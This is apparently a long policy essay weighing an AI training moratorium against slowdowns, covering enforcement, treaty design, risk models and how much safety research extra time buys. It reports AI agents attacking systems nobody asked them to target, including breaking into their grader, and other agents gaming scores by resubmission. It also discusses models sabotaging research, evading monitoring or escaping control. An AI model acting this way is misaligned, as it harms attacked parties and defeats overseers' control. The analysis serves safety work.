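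The number of people able to break a moratorium would also grow. Barnett thought it should eventually be possible to train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ operations, based on an estimate of how much computation the human brain does. In 2023 that many operations cost around $1 million. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945, so even if an international ban on chip-making raised prices elevenfold, hardware progress could undo the increase in about a decade. Better training methods have reduced costs faster. In image recognition, they halved the compute needed for a given performance about every nine months. If both trends continued, they would undo an elevenfold increase in about two years.

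Researchers find many of those better methods in small experiments and share them in papers. Stopping this work would mean policing what people study and write. Barnett concludes that sustaining a ban for more than a few decades would plausibly take a global police state, though he is unsure how well humanity can coordinate. The resulting distrust and corruption might outlast the ban. Another AI researcher, Quintin Pope, argued around the same time that AI already tends to centralise power and that policy should not make this worse.

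The EleutherAI researcher shared this fear of permanent tyranny and used it to argue against a pause. The researcher argued that full enforcement was unlikely and would be dangerous if it happened, so people should judge a pause on the assumption that it would be only partly enforced.

But a moratorium could be stricter than a national law with gaps without requiring a world police state. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training and restrict dangerous AI research. It would include verification because the two sides don't trust each other. People could keep using today's AI applications. Inspecting very large data centres is much less intrusive than watching everyone who owns a computer, though the limits on research come closer to what Barnett fears.

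Racing can also concentrate power, if it leaves one company or country far ahead. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan, published in July, for a verified slowdown in which several companies in several countries would advance together, perhaps over a decade instead of a single year. That would spread power more widely than a race with one winner. But over a decade, training costs would fall enough that inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller projects or accept more gaps.

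## The case for slowing instead of stopping, and the case for waiting for a treaty

Some people who want more time for safety research think the leading developers are going too fast, but reject an immediate American halt. Amodei would slow those developers without stopping them, and only by as much as their lead over China allows. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would stop dangerous training, but thinks a halt can work only if it covers nearly every country.

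### Slowing within the lead

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents and were capable of little deception or hacking. Studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The EleutherAI researcher made a similar objection at the time. But Amodei thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal about how AI goes wrong. He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

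Two developments persuaded Amodei to call for a slowdown. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems have become better at building their successors. The second is that a swarm of AI agents from OpenAI attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The main victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to break into the program that was grading their work. They did little damage, but Amodei fears that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

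His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as staff of the testing organisation METR, roughly the access its own employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need the government's help, because some of this coordination is legally difficult.
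3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else and has since begun working with evaluators. None of the steps would halt training. Companies would take as long as they needed to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

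In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects stopping. He worries that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, which is a reason to oppose a halt that binds only democracies, but not one that China joins. His case against a worldwide halt therefore rests mainly on his belief that developers can make AI safe while they continue building it. He says the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is going on inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, so people are wrong to picture AI development as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks developers can make the risks very small if they make the right choices.

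Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but thinks even Anthropic's best practices are far from good enough for superintelligence. Lifland, who wants many years of slowdown, also doubts that one or two years would be enough. This disagreement matters because slowing within the lead cannot gain much more than a year or two. Lifland and colleagues put the American lead in raw capability at four to eight months. They guess that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, so domestic rules could gain a year or so at most. If China seemed about to overtake, the United States could speed up again.

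The United States may be able to lengthen its lead. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei wants Congress to pass three bills that would tighten controls on chip technology. Better security might also help. Lifland and colleagues point out that American companies cannot yet protect their models from foreign governments, so China might steal superhuman AI soon after an American company built it. Going slower while improving security could leave the United States further ahead when the lead matters most.

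### What Anthropic did alone

Security was one of the main reasons Anthropic gave for moving the start of its next model's pretraining from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights (the parameters a thief would need to copy it). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would postpone the run further if necessary.

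Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. One commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and was about to spend the time on post-training anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a sham, someone inside the company would probably expose it.

Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on improving the capabilities of later models. Amodei has proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days at first and let a regulator lengthen the period substantially.

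Lifland used the AI Futures Project's scenario model to estimate how much time these measures would gain. The model covers the takeoff period, which runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. Its inputs are judgments, and its results are medians of very wide ranges. Delaying pretraining by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The waiting periods do more:

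| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days, kept up throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimate for the longer period assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Anthropic has promised only an experiment, so even the two weeks in the table may never happen.

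Six weeks without pretraining gains so little because almost everything else continues. Researchers go on testing ideas and improving the models they already have, and they can use the idle chips for experiments. By January they will also know better ways to train the new model than they did in November. What the company mainly loses is the help the new model would have given its researchers. Suppose the new model would have made research 6% faster than the old one does. Then six weeks without it cost 6% of six weeks, or about two and a half days of progress. (The 6% is invented, to show how a delay of weeks can shrink to days.)

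A waiting period has more effect because it applies to every new model. Each model starts helping with research later, so its successor arrives later, and the successor must wait as well. The delays don't add up to a full waiting period per model, because researchers can keep using the previous model. In the table, the delay to fully automated AI research is about as long as one waiting period, and the delay to the later milestone is nearly twice as long.

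Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, since Anthropic could lose much of its lead over OpenAI or Google while postponing dangerous AI by days. If so, the main benefit must come from how Anthropic uses the six weeks. Better protection for its weights would be worth having even if dangerous AI arrived on the same date. What rival companies do in the meantime also matters.

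### Four rules and what inspectors would have to see

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues proposed four rules that a government could use to bind all its companies at once. They suggested starting with the simplest rule and moving on as inspectors gained experience.

The simplest option is a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable, including models that companies use only internally. The government could impose this stopgap with almost no preparation.

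The next option is compute floors, which are minimum shares of a company's compute that must go to particular uses. Lifland and colleagues suggest at least 70% for running models for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Companies might pass off capabilities work as safety research, and inspectors would struggle to tell the two apart. So companies would have to publish the results and nearly all the code from their safety share. A company that used this compute to improve its models would then pay the whole cost but share the benefit with every competitor.

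But publication would make companies hesitate to run safety experiments on their real production code, because competitors would see it, and experiments on other code may teach researchers less. Lifland and colleagues would therefore start the safety floor at about 5%, let researchers ask inspectors for permission to keep some details secret, and raise the floor once the arrangement seemed to work. They assume that even with a 25% floor, some of the safety research would make models more capable, by about as much as spending another 5% of the company's compute directly on capabilities.

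Instead of compute floors, a government could impose a waiting period before companies use a new model for their own research. Lifland and colleagues suggest nine months, at least three times as long as the period Amodei proposes. Companies would probably release a model to the public before using it this way, so society would see new capabilities sooner relative to the laboratories. The rule would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage AI research or secretly train its successor to share its goals. It slows development most when AI does most of the research, so people who doubt that AI will speed up research much have less reason to oppose it.

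The last rule is a risk ceiling, which caps the risk that a company may create per month. Several outside assessors would estimate each company's risk over a coming period, and the government would combine their estimates using the same weights for every company. Lifland and colleagues illustrate this with a takeoff that would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75% chance of a permanent AI takeover. They suppose that a good risk assessment system could cut that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, the ceiling would be roughly 1% per company per month. If each company used its full allowance for 18 months, the total risk would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%.

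They admit that 1% a month is an enormous risk. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Their example also doesn't show that under a monthly ceiling, the total risk can grow with each extra month of development. If the rule stretched takeoff to 30 months and the companies still used their full allowance, the total would rise to about 60%. The ceiling would have to fall as development slowed, or a slow takeoff could be more dangerous than a fast one under the same rule.

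Inspectors would need to see very different things under the four rules:

| Rule | What inspectors must observe |
| --- | --- |
| Temporary pause | Whether the company uses any compute for something other than running existing models for customers |
| Compute floors | How much compute goes to each use, and whether the company publishes the work from its safety share |
| Waiting period | When each model finished training, and whether the work it does inside the company counts as AI research |
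| Risk ceiling | How the company trains, guards and monitors its models, and what it would do if one misbehaved or turned out more capable than expected |

Inspectors can enforce a pause or compute floors mostly by counting chips and hours. Enforcing a waiting period requires some judgment, partly because companies keep adjusting models and could argue about when training ended. Enforcing a risk ceiling is almost entirely a matter of judgment. Companies would press the assessors to call their models safe, and a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. Compute floors set the same percentages for every company, so favouritism is easier to spot.

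Lifland and colleagues still prefer the risk ceiling if a government can run it well. Compute floors gain most of their extra time early in takeoff, when AI systems are less useful for safety research and less dangerous. Under a risk ceiling, companies slow down when the danger is high and can also meet the limit by withdrawing a misbehaving model or choosing a safer design.

None of the rules works if inspectors lose their access. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. But commenters on the AI Futures Project's proposals pointed out that bank supervisors have a legal right to be there, whereas METR's access to Anthropic is voluntary. A company could let evaluators in until a finding would hold up a training run, then restrict their access.

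In August the AI Futures Project's team disagreed about when to begin aggressive pacing. They all thought it would be right once AI could fully automate software engineering, but some saw little or no benefit in starting immediately. By December the project was recommending an American pause on AI research as soon as possible.

### Waiting for a treaty

The policy researcher David Manheim argues that a pause nobody monitors favours the least responsible developers. If five companies promise to stop for six months and one secretly continues, only the four honest ones lose six months of progress. An honest company also can't prove that it has stopped, so its rivals may cheat because they suspect it of cheating. Anyone who accepts this argument should want monitoring in place before a pause begins. Amodei's plan partly does this by starting with evaluators inside companies, but it leaves developers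 in other countries unmonitored until its last step.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about countries in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both figures are rough judgments, and the first is about half of Lifland and colleagues' estimate.

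Both gains fall far short of what Scher and colleagues think is necessary. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that can last for decades if needed. Governments might lift it once researchers had reliably solved alignment problems for years and experts agreed that their methods worked. Scher and colleagues are also sceptical of using AI to do the safety research in a short pause, because early systems may not be able to solve the problem and more capable ones may not be trustworthy enough to use.

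Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a fortieth of what Meta used for the largest Llama 3.1 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take a week to complete a run of 10²² operations and two years to complete one of 10²⁴, so small unmonitored groups could do little harm with 2025 training methods.

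Better methods would change that. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, 16 chips could do in about four weeks what would take them two years today. So the treaty would also restrict research on more efficient training and better AI chips. This restriction is one of the treaty's most controversial parts, but without it inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers.

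*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an earlier draft from 2023, borrowed from agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons. The MIRI draft is unusually explicit about countries that refuse to join. Members would normally not sell these countries AI chips or chipmaking machines. Non-members could still rent monitored chips inside member countries, though members could withdraw that access too. A country that wanted its own AI industry would therefore have a reason to sign.

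If a country built dangerous AI anyway, members could impose sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage its projects with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The attacking country would have to state publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and other members would agree not to retaliate. Leaving the treaty would not protect a country from attack. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters first.

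The geographical gap would then be much narrower than under a national law, because a country that refused to sign still could not safely continue its training runs. That depends on whether other countries believe the threat. Members might be willing to strike a small state's only large data centre, but a threat to bomb a nuclear-armed country would be much less believable. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, on which the draft is partly modelled, probably limited the number of countries with nuclear weapons, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired them. Scher and colleagues think that even one uncontrolled superintelligence would be too many, so their treaty would have to work better than the Non-Proliferation Treaty has.

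China and the United States would also hold a good deal of power over the treaty's inspections. They would be the first members of its council, which could order a surprise inspection only by consensus. Either could therefore block an inspection of itself, and the other would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to sign. They sketch a gradual route in which the United States and China first issue joint declarations and track chips, then warn each other before large training runs, and negotiate limits on training only in the third stage. The think tank IFP proposes a similar start, with the American government using its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. But companies could go on training as fast as they liked during these early stages.

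Waiting could make the treaty harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues designed it mainly to stop the training of new models, because in 2025 existing models did not seem able to help much in building superintelligence. They warned that once models could automate much of AI research, governments would also have to control how people used existing models, which would require more intrusive monitoring. By September 2026 Amodei was saying that progress had sped up mainly because AI was getting better at building its successors. A treaty that restricted only training might already be too weak.

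Lifland names the MIRI draft as one possible goal for negotiations with China, but wants American companies to stop building more capable models before the talks begin. Chinese companies could still build such models while diplomats worked out how to monitor them.

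## How much safety a gained month buys

A moratorium makes AI safer only if researchers can turn the extra time into safer systems. Nobody has measured how well they can do this. The evidence so far is a few mathematical models, which depend on guesses, and some recent experiments in which AI systems do safety research.

### Danger from using a system and danger from training the next one

Waiting carries its own risk. A capable AI system could do something catastrophic in any month that people keep it running, so this danger, which modellers call state hazard, grows with time. Training a stronger system is also dangerous, because nobody knows beforehand how it will behave. This second danger, called step hazard, grows with each advance in capability, however long the advance takes. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, traces the distinction to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

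A slowdown spreads the same advances over more months. Suppose, with invented numbers, that today's best system has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each month, and that training its successor adds a one-off risk of 5%. The total risk is about 11% if a developer trains the successor after six months, and about 17% if it waits twelve. So if researchers learn nothing in the extra six months, the delay only makes a catastrophe more likely.

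Now suppose they learn enough to halve the successor's hazards. This removes 2.5 points of risk from its training and, if the successor would otherwise carry a 3% risk per month in use, another 1.5 points for every month that people use it. The delay added 6 points of risk, so the total reduction exceeds that within three months of the successor's arrival.

### Gan's model of a takeoff

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models one leading AI company during the takeoff period. In the model, a catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Gan assumes that at full speed the company uses 50% of its compute to make models more capable, 5% to make them safer and 45% to serve customers. Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months whatever the company does.

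Progress accelerates because compute grows and better models do research faster. The takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed, but the company covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months. About three quarters of the danger falls then.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which protects every later system. If F is the capability of the company's best model, the hazard per month is

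hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the state hazard of a model with capability F, k(F) is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, and speed is how many units the company gains per month. The last factor is the share of the danger that remains after safety research. With no safety knowledge, S is 0 and all the danger remains. Each 0.69 added to S halves the remaining danger. The total hazard over the whole period is H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

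At the usual 5% effort, S grows by 0.086 a month, so each month of research reduces all later hazard by about 8.3%. A year of research leaves about 36% of that hazard, or e^(−12 × 0.086).

Gan derived the 0.086 from a guess by Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, not from data on safety research. They guessed that a good risk assessment system could cut the risk of a full-speed takeoff from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats that system as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, then calculates how productive safety research must be to reach 40%. A 75% probability corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386. Knowledge gained during the pause reduces this to 0.493, or 36% of its original value. The year of waiting adds 0.018, and the total of 0.511 corresponds to 40%. The 36% therefore restates the guess in different units and is not further evidence for it.

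If the guess is right, the model can be used to calculate how much an extra month reduces the risk. The month adds knowledge, m, which reduces all the hazard still ahead, A. It also means one more month with the current AI model, at a hazard of w. The net reduction in hazard is mA − w. At the start of takeoff this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 3 percentage points. If the company moves its capability compute into safety research during that month, the probability falls by about 6 points instead.

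Later months add less safety, because less danger lies ahead and the current model is more dangerous to keep running. From about month 16, an extra month at the usual effort increases the risk.

A month is also worth less to someone who starts out more optimistic. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% to 10%. If the full-speed risk is 10% and safety research is just as productive, a year's pause at the start reduces the risk to about 4%, or about half a percentage point a month.

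### If safety research achieves nothing

Gan also runs the model assuming that safety research produces no knowledge. In that case, compute floors raise the probability of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, because the company spends longer at every level of capability. A waiting period raises it by about 17 points, because it slows the company most near the end of takeoff, when the AI models in use are most dangerous.

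A 12-month pause at the start still lowers the risk by about 5 points. The company waits with a fairly harmless model while its compute quadruples, then passes through the dangerous levels faster than it would have without the pause. If the pause starts after about month 13, the danger of waiting outweighs this gain.

Faster progress helps here only because Gan assumes that doubling the speed no more than doubles the step hazard per month. People who fear a compute overhang, the unused capacity that builds up during a halt, think very fast progress is disproportionately dangerous. If they are right, the early pause could raise the risk too.

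### Learn, then replay

Gan examines a plan called "learn, then replay", in which the company puts all its compute into safety research for the first year of takeoff and trains nothing more capable. It then follows the development path it would have followed anyway, exactly a year late.

The second part takes much less of the company's compute than it would have a year earlier. At full speed, capability research uses half the compute. The company's compute quadruples during the year of learning, so the same amount of research then needs only an eighth of it, and the company can spend the other seven eighths on safety. This stays true throughout the replay, since at each stage the company has four times the compute it would have had without the delay.

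At the fitted productivity of safety research, the probability of catastrophe is 2% with this plan and 75% at full speed. If research is only 0.69 times as productive, the probability with the plan is 8%. Gan chose 0.69 because it is the lowest productivity at which the plan keeps the hazard below a ceiling of about 5% a month, or 1.6% for each of three companies.

Customers get nothing for 30 months, which Gan counts as a loss of 13% of the value they would have received over five years. This result depends heavily on the assumption that compute keeps growing regardless, because a company with no customers would struggle to pay for compute that doubles every six months. A regulator who is confident in the fitted productivity could use a milder version, in which the company learns for 7.5 months, then gives 21% of its compute to capabilities, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. That also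 leaves a risk of 8%, and customers lose about 4% of the five-year value.

The plan works so well because Gan assumes that lessons from early models help keep much stronger ones safe. If half that knowledge is lost by the end of takeoff, the plan stays under the ceiling only if safety research is slightly more productive than the fitted value. The EleutherAI researcher objected that weak models teach researchers little, which is a reason to expect such losses.

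The plan also needs a year's delay, which is the most the model allows. Gan takes this limit from Lifland and colleagues' guess about how long China would need to catch up, but the model doesn't include a rival. Without safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final system would be about 57 times the ceiling. The company would need about 17 months to learn enough to close that gap with all its compute in safety research, and it has 30 months (18 of takeoff plus the year's delay). The task would therefore be impossible under any plan if research were less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan's fitted value. With only six months of permitted delay, that threshold rises to about 0.72, so a shorter lead makes a given level of safety depend on more optimistic assumptions about research.

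### Where the freed compute goes

A pause frees the half of the company's compute that was making models more capable. If all of that goes to safety research, its share of compute rises from 5% to 55%. Gan assumes strongly diminishing returns, so researchers learn only about 2.2 times as fast. Even so, a year-long pause leaves about 11% of later hazard. If the company instead uses all its compute to serve customers, researchers learn half as fast as usual, mostly by watching the models already in use, and a year-long pause leaves about 60%.

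In Gan's model, a pause that sends the freed compute to safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 20%, while one that sends all compute to customers cuts it only to about 63%, if each starts at its best date. The AI Futures Project's stopgap is the second kind. It is easy to enforce because all compute goes to customers, but it reduces the probability by less than a quarter as much as the first kind, which would require inspectors to tell safety research from capability research.

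Gan also compares these pauses with other rules, setting each so that no capability arrives more than 12 months late. The table gives the percentage-point change in the probability of catastrophe if safety research is more or less productive than the fitted value. Gan rescales the hazards in each row so that going at full speed always carries a 75% risk.

| Productivity of safety research | Pause, freed compute to safety | Pause, all compute to customers | Compute floors | Waiting period | Risk ceiling |
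| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A quarter of fitted value | −20.8 | −6.4 | −15.3 | +12.1 | +24.5 |
| Half | −35.0 | −8.2 | −34.7 | +6.4 | +20.8 |
| Fitted value | −54.8 | −12.3 | −58.6 | −6.8 | −10.5 |
| 1.5 times | −65.5 | −16.7 | −68.1 | −20.3 | −60.1 |

The rules that move a lot of compute into safety early help in every row. The risk ceiling, which Lifland and colleagues prefer, does harm when research is weak. The company then has to slow down sharply near the end of takeoff, and a lower hazard over many more months can add up to a higher total risk. The company in Gan's model responds to the ceiling only by slowing down and moving the freed compute to safety. Real companies could also withdraw dangerous models or choose safer designs, so a real ceiling might do better.

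Some of the benefit is available without any delay. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), the company moves compute from serving customers to safety research and leaves capability research alone. If it does most of the extra safety work early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% for someone who starts with the lower estimate. Customers lose about two months' worth of services, but every capability arrives on its original date. This is an attractive first step for a country worried about rivals that a moratorium wouldn't bind, because it doesn't reduce the country's lead. A moratorium should be credited only with the safety it adds beyond this reallocation.

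### What AI systems can do for safety research

Amodei now thinks a slowdown is worthwhile partly because researchers can learn much more from today's models than from those of 2023. Experiments from 2026 support this for some kinds of safety work.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. These included deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, and revealing private information. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each method for about half an hour on a single chip, and shared the results. They could not train the small model to copy a stronger one.

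The best methods reduced all ten failures on tests that the agents had never seen, with little loss of general ability. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the people worked on. The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

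On flattery, two full teams of agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. The agents cheated in 2.4% of attempts, most often by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

Another experiment is closer to what would happen in a takeoff. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. So a weaker model can do useful alignment work on a slightly stronger one, at least where a test can measure the result.

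Many of the most worrying problems have no such test. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may be too rare or too new to have a benchmark. Others may appear only when a system works by itself for days, so each experiment would take far longer than half an hour. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

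Without a test, somebody has to judge which research is worth doing, and AI systems are still bad at this. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. They used 92 pairs for which an experienced researcher had a strong preference after discussing the proposals with a colleague. Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and almost all the models were statistically hard to distinguish from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of agents.

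The test is small, with a margin of error of about ten points for each model. A commenter on *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers found the task hard too, agreeing only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. But *IdeaTaste* (2026), a larger study of research in general, found a similar weakness. It compared more than 90,000 proposals from six language models with papers that people in the same fields later published. The models addressed similar problems but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. Expert reviewers, who did not know which proposals came from AI, marked the AI proposals down most on their chances of success.

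These results suggest that the value of a gained month depends heavily on the problem. For failures that a test can measure, agents can try hundreds of fixes in a few days, so researchers are short of compute more than time, and a pause would be wasted if all the compute went to customers. For problems that nobody knows how to measure, progress still depends on people, and extra compute can't replace the months they need to think, argue and discover their mistakes. If those problems are most likely to cause a catastrophe, Gan's 8.3% a month is probably too optimistic, at least until models get better at judging research.

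### When a pause is worth most

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the interests of people alive today. Waiting lets researchers make the launch of superintelligence safer, but about 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a safe superintelligence might cure. Bostrom expects researchers to learn the most once they can study the dangerous system itself.

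Waiting makes sense only while the launch is getting safer faster than people are losing their chance to benefit from it. An early launch is therefore better when safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because a short wait is enough. The best wait is longest when progress is between these extremes or the initial risk is very high.

Bostrom then lets the speed of safety progress change over time. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once developers have a system that could serve as AGI but have not yet deployed it widely, researchers can test that system and use it in their work. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". It fades as researchers solve the easier problems.

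In one of the eight scenarios in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. The risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about three and a half months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year or less after that. The best pause after AGI arrives lasts about nine months if the initial risk is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 50%. When people can also choose how quickly to reach AGI, they often do best by getting there sooner and then pausing.

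These rates are guesses, as Gan's are, but comparing them shows how much people disagree about the value of time. Gan's 8.3% a month is about 64% a year, close to the rate Bostrom uses only for the first few months with AGI. At the 5% to 10% a year Bostrom assumes before AGI, a gained month would remove less than 1% of later risk. Someone who accepts Bostrom's rates would see little point in a moratorium now and would want to save the lead for later.

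Gan tests a milder form of this idea. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff period and half the early knowledge fades, the best time to begin a year-long pause moves from the start of takeoff to about month 9. Waiting until then reduces the final risk only from 30% to 27%. But Bostrom's safety windfall speeds up research more than tenfold, which would favour a late pause much more strongly.

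The two models also differ on how dangerous it is to wait with a nearly finished system. In Bostrom's basic model, people face only their ordinary chance of dying during the pause. Doubling that chance shortens the nine-month pause to three and a half months. In Gan's model, keeping the final system running for a month without improving it would carry a risk of about 45% if the company had developed it at full speed. A late pause is a good plan only if developers can contain the system while they study it. If they can't, they should pause earlier, when their systems are advanced enough to learn from but not yet able to escape control.

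A late pause also works only if the careful developers can stop at that point, which may be hard if they have raced to get there. But Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help.

Much of the criticism of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* concerns whose interests it counts. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, describes it as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. A commenter on the paper objected that the calculation leaves out almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work and says the results do not by themselves imply any particular policy. Counting future people would justify longer pauses, because extinction would then be far worse than the deaths that occur while everyone waits. It would not change the argument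 that some months are more useful to safety researchers than others.

### What to measure

According to Gan, a regulator most needs to know how much safety research lowers the hazard, and how much of that protection carries over to stronger models. The regulator doesn't need an exact answer, but to promise both the 5% monthly ceiling and a delay of no more than a year, it would need confidence that a month of the usual effort removes at least about 6% of later hazard. If the true figure might be below about 5%, no rule could guarantee both.

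Researchers can count how often models behave dangerously in tests, although they can't count catastrophes. A company could give one copy of a model a month of safety work and another copy six months. A separate team, which had not seen the safety methods, would then test how often each copy deceived its operators, sabotaged its work or tried to avoid monitoring. The difference would show what the five extra months had achieved. The company could then apply the methods unchanged to its next two generations of models and see how much of the improvement survived. Anthropic's six-week delay could provide a small version of this experiment if the company published what the time had changed.

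The tests would have to include failures that nobody was trying to fix. Chen and colleagues suggest training a system to predict the failures of one generation of models from what researchers knew about the previous one. Its record would show how often new models fail in ways that earlier safety work could not have prepared for. Some safety research, such as planning for risks that don't exist yet, gets no experimental feedback. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) presents three benchmarks of how well models reason in such work. These could show when AI systems become useful for such research too.

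Such experiments would still measure common misbehaviour better than rare disasters, and a model might recognise the tests and behave well only during them. But if most of the improvement survived two generations, there would be a good case for using the available lead early. If most of it disappeared, an early moratorium would add little safety, and it would be better to save the time for when more dangerous systems exist.

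## How fast unbound developers catch up

A leading developer needs to know how much time its lead gives it, whether it uses that time early or saves it for later. Amodei's rule of slowing only within the lead, which Bauschard discusses in *The Race to What?* (2026), would allow a developer with a six-month lead to delay for six months. But followers may take longer than that to catch up if the leader stops, because they would have less to copy. How much longer depends on how much of their progress comes from copying, which nobody has measured.

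### How long the lead is

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one index of capability. By that measure, American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. According to Digital Today, it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

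Another comparison gives a smaller figure. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have averaged four months behind the best closed ones. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the Chinese lag on this index can't have averaged much more than four months.

Some estimates are lower still. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at two to three months, down from 12–14 months. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index calls the gap effectively closed, and Business Today (2026) reports that the top American model led by only 2.7% in March. But a lead of a few per cent can represent several months of progress. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 scored about 2% higher than o3, which OpenAI had released four months earlier.

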